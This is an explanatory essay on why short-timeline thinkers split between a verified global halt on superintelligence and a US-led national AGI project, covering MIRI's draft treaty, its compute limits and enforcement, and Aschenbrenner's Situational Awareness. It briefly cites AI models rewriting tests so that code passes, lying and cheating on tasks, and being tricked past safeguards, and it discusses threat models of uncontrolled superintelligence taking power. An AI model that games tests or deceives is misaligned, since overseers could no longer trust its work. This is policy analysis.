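# Why people who expect AGI soon split between a global halt and a national AGI project

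## What the two camps agree on, and why it does not settle policy

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers and writers have short timelines, meaning they believe AGI will probably arrive within a few years. They disagree sharply about what governments should do. Some want a halt, meaning a verified international stop to work that advances AI towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely. Others want a national project, in which the United States government and its allies build AGI and superintelligence before China or any other rival does.

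The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that turned from technical work towards policy in 2023, is a leading advocate of a halt. It worries mainly about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. A coding model that is told to make a program pass its tests, and rewrites the tests instead, is misaligned in a small way. Barnett and Scher (2025), writing for MIRI's technical governance team in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, want governments to build the means of shutting down dangerous AI work worldwide before they need it. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), likewise wants to "close the gates" to AGI and superintelligence.

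Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for a national project. He worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team until the company fired him in April 2024. He said he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document and OpenAI treated this as a leak, according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays, and launched a fund to invest in AGI. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) cited the fund as one reason to read the forecast with care. Barnett and Scher trace the plan for a national project to both Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic.

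### The shared forecast

Both camps expect AGI soon. Aschenbrenner reached this view by extending trend lines. One of them is compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI. *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening essay of his series, cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that training OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 took about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and that training GPT-4 in 2023 took between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵. He also tracked improvements in algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. He estimated that each trend gained about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly a tripling. He then added "unhobbling", the gains from giving a model tools or letting it reason in steps. He projected that four more years of this would bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he found it "strikingly plausible"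 that models could do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

MIRI's researchers reach a similar conclusion with less precision. In *The Problem* (2025), they say they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Barnett and Scher write of the 2020s or 2030s. The two camps do not share a date, but both believe that AGI may be a few years off and that a policy which fails in that case is a bad policy.

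The next step is for AI systems to take over AI research. An AI researcher reads papers, forms ideas, runs experiments and interprets the results, all at a computer, so Aschenbrenner thought AI would automate this job before jobs that need manual or laboratory work. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* he estimated that the chips of 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading AI lab. He concluded that these automated researchers could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less.

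He also listed what might slow them down. Experiments need compute, and adding researchers does not add compute, so he expected a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up progress about tenfold. The last tenth of a researcher's job might take a year or two longer to automate, which would put superintelligence at the end of the decade. He thought the strongest objection came from his friend James Bradbury, who argued that if extra researchers mattered so much, the tens of thousands of academics already working on machine learning should contribute more to progress at the leading laboratories than the little they do.

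Both camps take the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI progresses rapidly over months or a few years once AI systems do most AI research, from the mathematician I. J. Good, who described it in 1965. MIRI's version emphasizes hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and developers can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, also at MIRI, expect the feedback loop of AI improving AI to produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. They want their agreement to stop progress before any system can automate AI research at all.

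Both camps use the same precedent, which is weaker than they suggest. Aschenbrenner cites AlphaGo, and MIRI cites its successor AlphaGo Zero, which went from no knowledge of the board game Go to far beyond any human player in three days. Kannegieter objected that a program can learn from the clear win or loss at the end of every Go game, but most real tasks offer no such signal.

The forecast ends with a technology comparable in power to nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner expected it to give its holder a technological lead decisive enough to defeat any rival, even one with nuclear weapons. He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war, with 292 coalition deaths against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi deaths. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open a similar gap, because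 automated scientists would do decades of weapons research in that time. Swarms of tiny drones might even find and disable an enemy's missiles and submarines before it could fire.

Barnett and Scher agree with most of this. They list weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence among the dangers ahead, and they write that a superintelligence that did what its developers intended could give the United States a decisive advantage over all other nations. But they also write that such an outcome would be miraculous. Aschenbrenner treats superintelligence as a weapon that somebody will control, and his main question is who. MIRI's researchers expect that nobody will control it if it is built with present methods. The institute's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments do not step in.

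### Where forecasts stood in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, publishes some of the shortest timelines. In April 2026 its director moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep even if that meant dismissing all its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the project's dates only slightly in August. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers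 without any AI. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, the median expert put AGI at 2050, and the median superforecaster, a person with a proven record in forecasting contests, put it at 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the survey set a high bar for AGI, requiring AI to be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has since warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

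The November jump rests largely on a single report. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI progress there was running at very roughly twice its earlier pace (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI) that the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. OpenAI released richer data the same month and found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

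In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses internal OpenAI and Google data to argue that the tasks AI can handle in real work are much shorter than the fast forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing. Mowshowitz, who shares most of the alarm, writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50 percent. It is reasonable to treat 2027 as a real possibility, but outsiders cannot check most of the evidence that would make it the central expectation.

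### Why a deadline does not choose a policy

Some of the technical objections Kannegieter raised in August 2024 are now out of date. He cited a best score of 43 percent on the ARC puzzles, a test of abstract reasoning, but in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *Claude Opus 5* that the model had scored 97.5 percent on the original series. He was right, though, that a ten-year delay in AGI's arrival would change the policy advice, because governments would have time for safety research and for building trust with rivals, and could no longer excuse desperate measures. Neither a worldwide halt nor a crash programme looks urgent without short timelines, but this does not show that short timelines favour one over the other.

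Suppose everyone agreed that superintelligence would arrive in three years if nobody intervened. That would leave three years to finish alignment research, to negotiate a treaty and put inspectors in place, or to pull further ahead of China. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the general point that the pace of change would leave far less time than human institutions are designed for. A nearer date makes all three tasks harder, so the date alone does not settle which one to attempt.

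People choose a policy by combining their expected date for AGI with an estimate of how long a particular task will take. Barnett and Scher think alignment may need decades of dedicated effort, so they conclude that three years is far too short and AGI development must stop. Aschenbrenner thinks a safety treaty "seems fanciful", so he concludes that the United States must win the race. He also expected alignment to need extra time, but only about six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion. Much of the disagreement depends on these two estimates of how long alignment will take.

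The plans also affect the deadline differently. A successful halt postpones it, giving alignment researchers as long as the agreement holds. A national project leaves the deadline where it is or brings it closer, and researchers gain only as much time as the project's leaders are willing to give up from their lead.

The AI Futures Project forecasts progress about as fast as Aschenbrenner does, but its advice is close to MIRI's. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They say companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the model itself. Aschenbrenner feared the same theft but wanted to lock down the laboratories and keep going. Barnett and Scher set out four responses under one forecast: the halt, the national project, a continuation of today's light regulation,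 and a standoff in which great powers hold back each other's AI programmes by threatening to sabotage them.

Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive complicates all of these plans. Mowshowitz warns equally against plans that need more time than 2027 allows and plans that have no fallback if the crucial events come later. A treaty that loses support after two quiet years would fail his second test, and so would a national project that uses up all its political capital on a sprint.

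### Four beliefs that do the dividing

One of them is whether researchers can solve alignment in the time a front-runner could wait without losing its lead. If they need decades, the winner of the race gains nothing, because no one will control the system it builds. If they need months, a halt gives up a great deal for a problem that was nearly solved.

Another question is how far ahead of its rivals a country would be, and what winning would bring. A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the front-runner's current capability. Scher and colleagues guess that the American lead was about six months in 2025, meaning that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in that time if the United States paused on its own. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead of two years and thought that two months would leave no margin for safety. A national project would also have to use its lead, and Barnett and Scher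 doubt that it could gain stable control over other countries without causing a war or a seizure of power at home.

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. For instance, inspectors might visit a data centre to confirm that its chips are running an existing model and not training a new one. Scher and colleagues think such checks are practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which are hard to hide.

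The checks have to catch breakout, in which one party breaks an agreement, secretly or suddenly, so that it can reach superintelligence before others can respond. Aschenbrenner explained the danger by comparing it to nuclear arms control. The treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so cheating by building some more would have gained either one little. In a world with no warheads, a country that secretly built a few would dominate everyone else. He thought an AI treaty would resemble the second case, because a few months' head start could be decisive. The dispute is therefore about the length of the response window, the time between a breach and the point at which the others can no longer catch up with the violator or stop it.

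The last belief is about whether governments could set up either plan in time. Barnett and Scher concede that the political will for a halt does not exist, and that building the machinery for one would probably take months or more even if world leaders chose to start tomorrow. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner wrote that the laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months, or by June 2026 at the latest, unless they radically tightened security. If the forecast by Lifland and colleagues for 2027 is right, supporters of either plan had less than fourteen months left when it appeared.

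## The case for an international halt

Supporters of a halt argue from three premises. In their own terms, these are roughly:

1. If anyone, anywhere, builds superintelligence with present methods, it will probably kill everyone or permanently take power away from humanity.
2. Nobody knows how to prevent this, and AI developers are not on track to find out before the first superintelligence exists.
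3. A country that stops alone buys only months, because its nearest rival keeps going.

Advocates of a halt conclude that it must cover every country. They want the United States and China to lead it, because most frontier AI work happens there and few other governments could hold out against both.

MIRI's leaders think extinction is very likely, but a government could accept the case for a halt even if it thought extinction much less likely. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10 percent chance of extinction, a figure they say many experts accept, is enough to justify a treaty. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent. Scher and colleagues point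 out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

A 10 percent chance that superintelligence kills everyone is easier to accept than near certainty, but it makes the argument for a halt weaker. Nearly any way of not building superintelligence is better than building it if it will almost certainly kill everyone, but at 10 percent a government also has to weigh the risks of stopping. Someone who fears that a hostile state will build it first might accept the 10 percent estimate and still prefer to race.

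Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track because they have failed at much easier problems. Users can still trick today's models into giving answers that developers try to block, and the models still lie and cheat on tasks despite efforts to stop them.

The claim that the United States would gain only months by stopping alone is based on its six-month lead. If the United States and China both stopped but did not try to stop other countries, Scher and colleagues expect that the next-closest country would catch up in a couple of years, far too little time for a problem that they think may take decades. They add that nobody knows how far the present frontier is from superintelligence, so a rival that caught up would not necessarily be close to building it.

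### How short timelines enter

The three premises could all be true even if superintelligence were thirty years away. Scher and colleagues write only that timelines "may be short". They cite forecasters whose median dates for AI that automates AI research range from 2028 to 2033, and they say it is unclear how far away such AI is.

Supporters of a halt put more weight on the fact that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. In his 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher compared AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog, where the driver should brake now because he does not know where the edge is. The argument for braking now still requires some chance that the edge is close, since a driver who knew it was a hundred miles away could safely keep going for a while. The case for halting at some point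 therefore does not require short timelines, but the case for halting now depends on being unable to rule them out.

Delaying a halt also makes it harder to verify, whenever AGI might arrive. Each year more countries acquire AI chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator would need. Scher and colleagues doubt that any government now runs a large secret AI facility, but they expect that to change as governments realize how superintelligence would affect their power.

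Delaying a halt could also give developers time to train a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think governments could currently stop large training runs while letting people keep using existing models. If someone trained a model that could do most AI research itself, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would take much more intrusive inspections. For this reason, someone who expects AGI in the 2040s might still want negotiations to begin now.

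### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues published their draft on 18 November 2025. They modelled its fifteen articles on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft uses four numbers to define what countries may do with AI chips. It measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip.

| Limit | Rule | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Nobody may train a new model with more than this | Two years on 16 H100s, or under three hours on 100,000 |
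| 10²³ FLOP | Nobody may give an existing model more further training than this | About ten weeks on 16 H100s |
| 10²² FLOP | Anyone who trains a model with more than this needs approval and monitoring | About one week on 16 H100s |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Larger clusters must be in monitored sites | About $500,000 of chips in 2025 |

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that before training, so they would limit compute instead. They set the ceiling at 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below the training compute of strong mid-2025 models such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. They believe models trained below this ceiling with 2025 algorithms are not dangerous, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improve. The limit is strict, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it by mid-2025, including GPT-4.

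People could keep using those older models. Developers have published the weights of many of them (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves), so governments could not take them back. But governments could stop anyone from improving the models substantially, which is the purpose of the limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training.

Models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and hobbyists are unlikely to use that much by accident. Above that threshold, a developer would have to hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Officials could also use these runs to check whether models were getting better for the same compute, which would mean that someone was still improving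 algorithms despite the halt.

The limit of 16 chips reinforces the ceiling on training. Someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Very few individuals own that many. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement compares a cluster of this size to that of a well-funded university lab. Scher and colleagues did not go lower partly because clusters of fewer than 100 chips are already hard to find. In an August 2025 talk, Scher put the limit at eight chips, and the draft's commentary allows that governments might have to return to eight. Scher and colleagues describe many of these figures as best guesses that need more study.

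#### Restrictions on research

A fixed limit on compute would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls to a third each year. After three years at that rate, a developer could use 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that would take 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, which is within the range of estimates for GPT-4. The limit on clusters would weaken too. After two years, two chips could do what 16 do now, and eventually governments would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues think such monitoring may be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

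Progress could also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed for the same performance to about a seventh, a gain equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. A jump like that could give inspectors almost no warning.

The draft therefore restricts research on much better or much cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to manufacture those chips. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest, and governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned part. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

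Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens worked it out independently. The comparison is limited because knowledge of how to train AI is already widespread. In his talk, Scher called the research ban one of the plan's weak points because countries would find it hard to verify that others were complying.

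#### Who would decide

An Executive Council would run the agreement, and at first the United States and China would be its only members. The council could act only when both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by a technical body that would set standards and coordinate inspectors. The head of that body could change the compute limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

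An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Its council had fifteen seats, five for the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten for elected countries, and a majority could make most decisions. Scher and colleagues switched to two members because a small council can change the rules faster and no agreement can work without those two.

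A serious drawback of the smaller council is that China or the United States could block a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory, because the new draft requires the whole council's consent for such inspections. The majority vote in the earlier version would have prevented this. Each country would therefore have to rely more on its own intelligence agencies, which it could use without the other's consent.

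#### Enforcement and withdrawal

A government with credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence would normally start with economic sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy the data centre by military force. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and why, and stop once the danger had passed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

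Countries that never joined or that left would face the same treatment. To leave, a country would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters during that time. Scher and colleagues included this because North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and then built weapons.

They wrote the use of force into the text because they think deterrence works only if everyone knows what will happen. Their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998, Stuxnet (a computer virus that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010), and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so these precedents are a poor guide to what would happen if the violator were China or the United States.

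#### The staged version

Scher and colleagues concede that governments were not ready to sign such an agreement in 2025, so they also describe a gradual route. The American and Chinese leaders would first promise not to use AI to start cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals, and each country would begin tracking its own chips. The two governments would then set up secure lines of communication, report their most important AI systems to each other every year, and give notice of large training runs. Next, they would negotiate limits and test ways to check compliance before the full agreement took effect. There are two later stages, one for the research needed to make superintelligence safe and one for building it.

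They call this one possible path, not a recommendation, and give no dates. The missing dates matter if AGI is two or three years away, because the first stages would not slow AI progress. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* includes a note advising against smaller first steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede five main drawbacks. People would miss out on benefits from more capable AI. The United States would give up its technological lead. Inspectors might learn military or commercial secrets. AI companies and financial markets would lose money. Governments would gain tools they could use for repression, including centralised computing, monitored training runs and lists of researchers.

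Scher and colleagues tried to preserve some of AI's benefits. People could still run today's models, and the technical body could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical systems from the limits, even the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. Countries could also keep making AI chips as long as inspectors could track them. Leaving the chips and factories in place makes the agreement less secure, because breakout could be quick. If governments destroyed them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other countries plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues accepted this risk because they believe monitoring can work and because keeping the chips preserves more of AI's benefits.

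A halt would cost much more than earlier treaties of this kind. Scher compared AI with CFCs, the ozone-damaging chemicals that governments banned under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. He said the CFC market was worth around $10 billion at the time, while Nvidia alone had a stock market value of $4 trillion in August 2025. Those two figures aren't directly comparable, and he roughly guessed that the AI industry was about thirty times larger than the CFC industry.

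He responds to the objection that a halt would give up the American lead by arguing that a lead in superintelligence is not worth having. Nuclear weapons give a country power over its enemies, but a misaligned superintelligence would destroy the country that built it along with its enemies. If he is right, the United States would give up very little by stopping, and China has the same reason to stop. His argument fails if alignment turns out to be easy.

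Scher and colleagues argue that the present course carries a greater risk of repression than a halt does. If a company did manage to build an aligned superintelligence, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from keeping that power forever. Their first premise implies that nobody would control a superintelligence, but the two arguments are consistent if extinction follows when alignment fails and dictatorship could follow when it succeeds. A supporter of the national project could reply that, if alignment succeeds, it matters a great deal who those few people are and what laws bind them.

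### Why they think nothing cheaper would work

Scher and colleagues list several alternatives to a halt, including tight regulation and licensing, a joint global AI project, and racing ahead while slowing down opponents. They reject all of them because nobody knows how to align advanced AI. Licensing officials could not tell a company how to build superintelligence safely, because they would not know either. Scher added that a plan to race ahead of China would leave only "a couple months" to solve every safety problem.

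This is a weak answer to the idea of a joint project. If the United States and China built superintelligence together, neither would have to fear that the other was about to overtake it, and they could go as slowly as they liked. Scher and colleagues accept something similar at the end of their plan, where they name a globally monitored AI project as one possible condition for lifting the halt. They want that project to begin after researchers have spent years showing that they can solve alignment problems and experts agree that the methods would work on superintelligence. The two ideas differ mainly in whether development continues during that research.

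Scher and colleagues give more attention to three other objections. One is that a short pause would be enough. They agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be enough, and they would rather prepare for a long halt that leaders can end early. Governments would also need at least some years to deal with mass unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, even if alignment proved easy.

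Others hope that AI systems will do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early AGI may be too weak to solve alignment and that stronger systems may not be safe to rely on.

A third group would build defences and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues think some AI-enabled weapons, possibly biological ones, would be cheap to use and nearly impossible to defend against. Other defences might work eventually but come too late. Governments might one day secure every power grid against AI hackers, for example, but capable AI hackers would probably exist before governments finished the work.

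### Other advocates of a halt

Tens of thousands of people signed a public statement in October 2025 that called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show what such a prohibition could look like in practice. Their suggested conditions for ending a halt include scientific consensus but do not mention public support.

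Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for governments to ban superintelligence. His argument in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) resembles MIRI's. He writes that no technical solution is in sight, and that superintelligence would be an agent with its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which people control. He also thinks there is little time left to impose a halt, because within a few years building superintelligence might take so little computing power that nobody could monitor it, and terrorists might eventually be able to do it.

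Miotti wants to ban less than MIRI does. In September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for "pacing" AI development, he replied in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing down would not remove the threat. He wants governments to prohibit superintelligence and let other AI development continue for defence and economic competitiveness. This is easier to win support for than a halt to nearly all progress in general-purpose AI. But if Scher is right that nobody can tell in advance where the danger begins, a government that bans only superintelligence still has to decide how far short of it developers must stop. Miotti does not propose a limit on training in either article.

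ControlAI has written bills for legislators to adopt. The British MP Alex Sobel introduced one on 8 September 2026 that would ban superintelligence in the United Kingdom and require the government to seek an international agreement. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses of Parliament then urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support such a ban. In the United States, ControlAI has shared a draft bill with congressional offices of both parties, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced their own legislation.

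Miotti's plan differs from MIRI's most in how it treats China. Scher and colleagues would make China an equal partner with a veto. Miotti, who does not want a global regulator, proposes that the United States and its allies ban superintelligence at home, sign bilateral agreements with other countries and deter anyone who tries to build it. He expects the United States and its allies to have the leverage because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

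This plan could start sooner because it does not have to wait for China. But if the United States stopped and China did not, Miotti's coalition would have only the few months gained by stopping alone, plus whatever time it could gain by withholding chips. Scher and colleagues note that China already has an emerging chip industry, and that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into the country.

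## The case for a national project

Aschenbrenner, unlike MIRI's researchers, expects that somebody will control superintelligence. His argument in *Situational Awareness* runs like this:

1. The country that leads in superintelligence will have a decisive advantage over all others.
2. China can compete for that position by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.
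3. A close race is the most dangerous situation, because neither side would dare to slow down for safety.
4. The United States and its allies therefore need a lead of about two years, and should be ready to spend part of it on safety.

His case for a government project also depends on the claim that private companies could neither keep such a lead nor use it well.

Besides military defeat, Aschenbrenner fears that a Chinese victory could let a dictator use superintelligence to rule forever. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order, but robotic police would obey, and AI systems could watch every citizen for signs of disloyalty. He writes that he supports democracy because he is unsure what the right values are, and free societies can notice their mistakes and change course.

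In 2024 he rated China's best models no higher than those of second-tier American laboratories, so he first had to explain why China was a serious rival. He pointed out that Chinese factories could already make chips with the same 7-nanometre process as Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100. He estimated that Huawei's version gave two to three times less performance for the money than Nvidia's chips. He thought China could afford this because making the chips is only a small part of a data centre's cost. He expected electricity to be the tighter limit. The largest cluster he foresaw would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total.

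He did expect American laboratories to stay well ahead in algorithms, which within a few years might help as much as having a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he thought a spy could pass on the essential recipe in a one-hour call. Worse, China could steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took fewer precautions.

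Chinese developers have since caught up partly by means other than theft. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blog essay that checks his forecasts against events up to May 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced leading methods by studying published papers and reverse-engineering American models. Locking down the laboratories would not have stopped that. Theft can't be ruled out from the public record, though, since successful spies try to leave no trace.

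He adds that a close race would create a military danger as well as leave less time for safety. Each side would have a strong reason to attack the other's data centres before the other's AI could design an impenetrable missile defence. If the laboratories had also failed to protect their models, countries such as North Korea might steal copies and use them to develop biological weapons.

An American crash programme might provoke the race Aschenbrenner fears. He argues that the leaps in capability that alert Washington will alert Beijing too, so the United States should plan for an all-out Chinese effort whatever it does. He allows that China's government might be incompetent or might hold back its own AI industry with regulation, but he would not count on it. If he is wrong and China would otherwise have moved slowly, an American project could cause the all-out Chinese effort that he uses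 to justify it.

A front-runner with a comfortable lead could delay its next model during the intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe.

### The project he expects

In *The Project*, the fourth essay of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He expects something close to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps a joint venture between the government, the AI laboratories and the big cloud computing companies. He thinks outright nationalisation of the AI companies is possible but not necessary. The laboratories would merge more or less "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), which he compares to the safety commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023.

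A few hundred researchers would then move to a secure site and work in rooms built for handling classified information. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress and even from the vice president. To avoid repeating this, Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

His plan would leave more in private hands than is usual for a weapons programme. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Under his plan, companies would help to build and run the whole system. He also expects them to sell civilian versions once the most dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing developed long-range bombers for the military and then used the same technology in the 707 airliner.

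Under Aschenbrenner's plan, the United States would build superintelligence with its allies. His model for the inner alliance is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt secretly agreed to pool their work on nuclear weapons. They promised not to use the weapons against each other, or against anyone else without each other's consent. Aschenbrenner would bring in Britain because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there, Japan and South Korea for their part in making chips, and other democracies for their industry. The allies would add talent and money, and would act as a check on how Washington used its power.

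He does not say whether the allies would get the veto that Britain had. Britain's experience should worry them either way, because in 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped the United States from sharing its nuclear secrets with Britain. An ally that gave up its own AI programme to join would be trusting a later Congress not to do the same.

### Why a government and not a company

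Aschenbrenner writes that he would "almost never" support heavy government involvement in an industry, and that he felt this way about AI until he worked at an AI laboratory. His first reason for making an exception is espionage. He thinks a private company probably cannot protect itself if stealing its models becomes the top priority of China's intelligence service. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, limits on their freedom to leave, and guards at the data centres. He says this alone is almost enough to justify a government project.

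The security argument justifies close government involvement in security, but it does not show that the laboratories must merge. Intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard buildings at several competing companies, as they already help to protect competing defence contractors. The case for a single project therefore depends on his other reasons.

One of those is the chain of command. The head of a company that controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the United States government without the help of employees, because AI would already have replaced most of them. Aschenbrenner has little faith in the arrangements that AI companies have made to restrain their leaders. OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but reinstated him within five days after about 700 employees threatened to resign. Aschenbrenner contrasts this with the courts,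 the Constitution and the officers who would refuse an illegal order, which have restrained the American military for more than two centuries even though it could seize power.

He calls this a Burkean argument, after the eighteenth-century writer Edmund Burke, who preferred institutions that had proved themselves over time. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* points out that Burke also distrusted sudden institutional change, which a crash programme on a secret site would be. Aschenbrenner's own account of dictatorship raises a further problem. He fears robotic forces in China because they would never disobey, but an American president with such forces would not have to worry about officers refusing illegal orders either. The project would therefore need new safeguards as well as the old ones, and Aschenbrenner leaves open what they should be.

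His other main reason is that competing companies cannot easily use a lead to pause for safety work. Suppose one American laboratory is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of another American laboratory. If it stops for six months to work on safety, the other laboratory overtakes it and the country as a whole does not slow down. A merged project could pause without this problem. Regulators might instead make every company pause at once, but Aschenbrenner doubts they could act quickly enough. He expects the intelligence explosion to be "more like fighting a war" than like writing safety standards.

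In his example of such a decision, the project's leaders are considering whether to delay the next training run by three months because tests of the latest model's alignment gave ambiguous results. Then they receive intelligence reports that China has stolen the model's weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. He doesn't say what they should do. A single project would have removed the pressure from American competitors, but once China had the weights, its leaders would be under much the same pressure as a company's. His case for safety therefore relies heavily on the project's security.

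### Win first, then make a deal

Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty made during the race because he thinks the temptation to break out would destroy it. Once it is clear the United States will win, he wants it to offer China and other adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and a ban on building superintelligence themselves. He expects them to agree because they would know they could not win.

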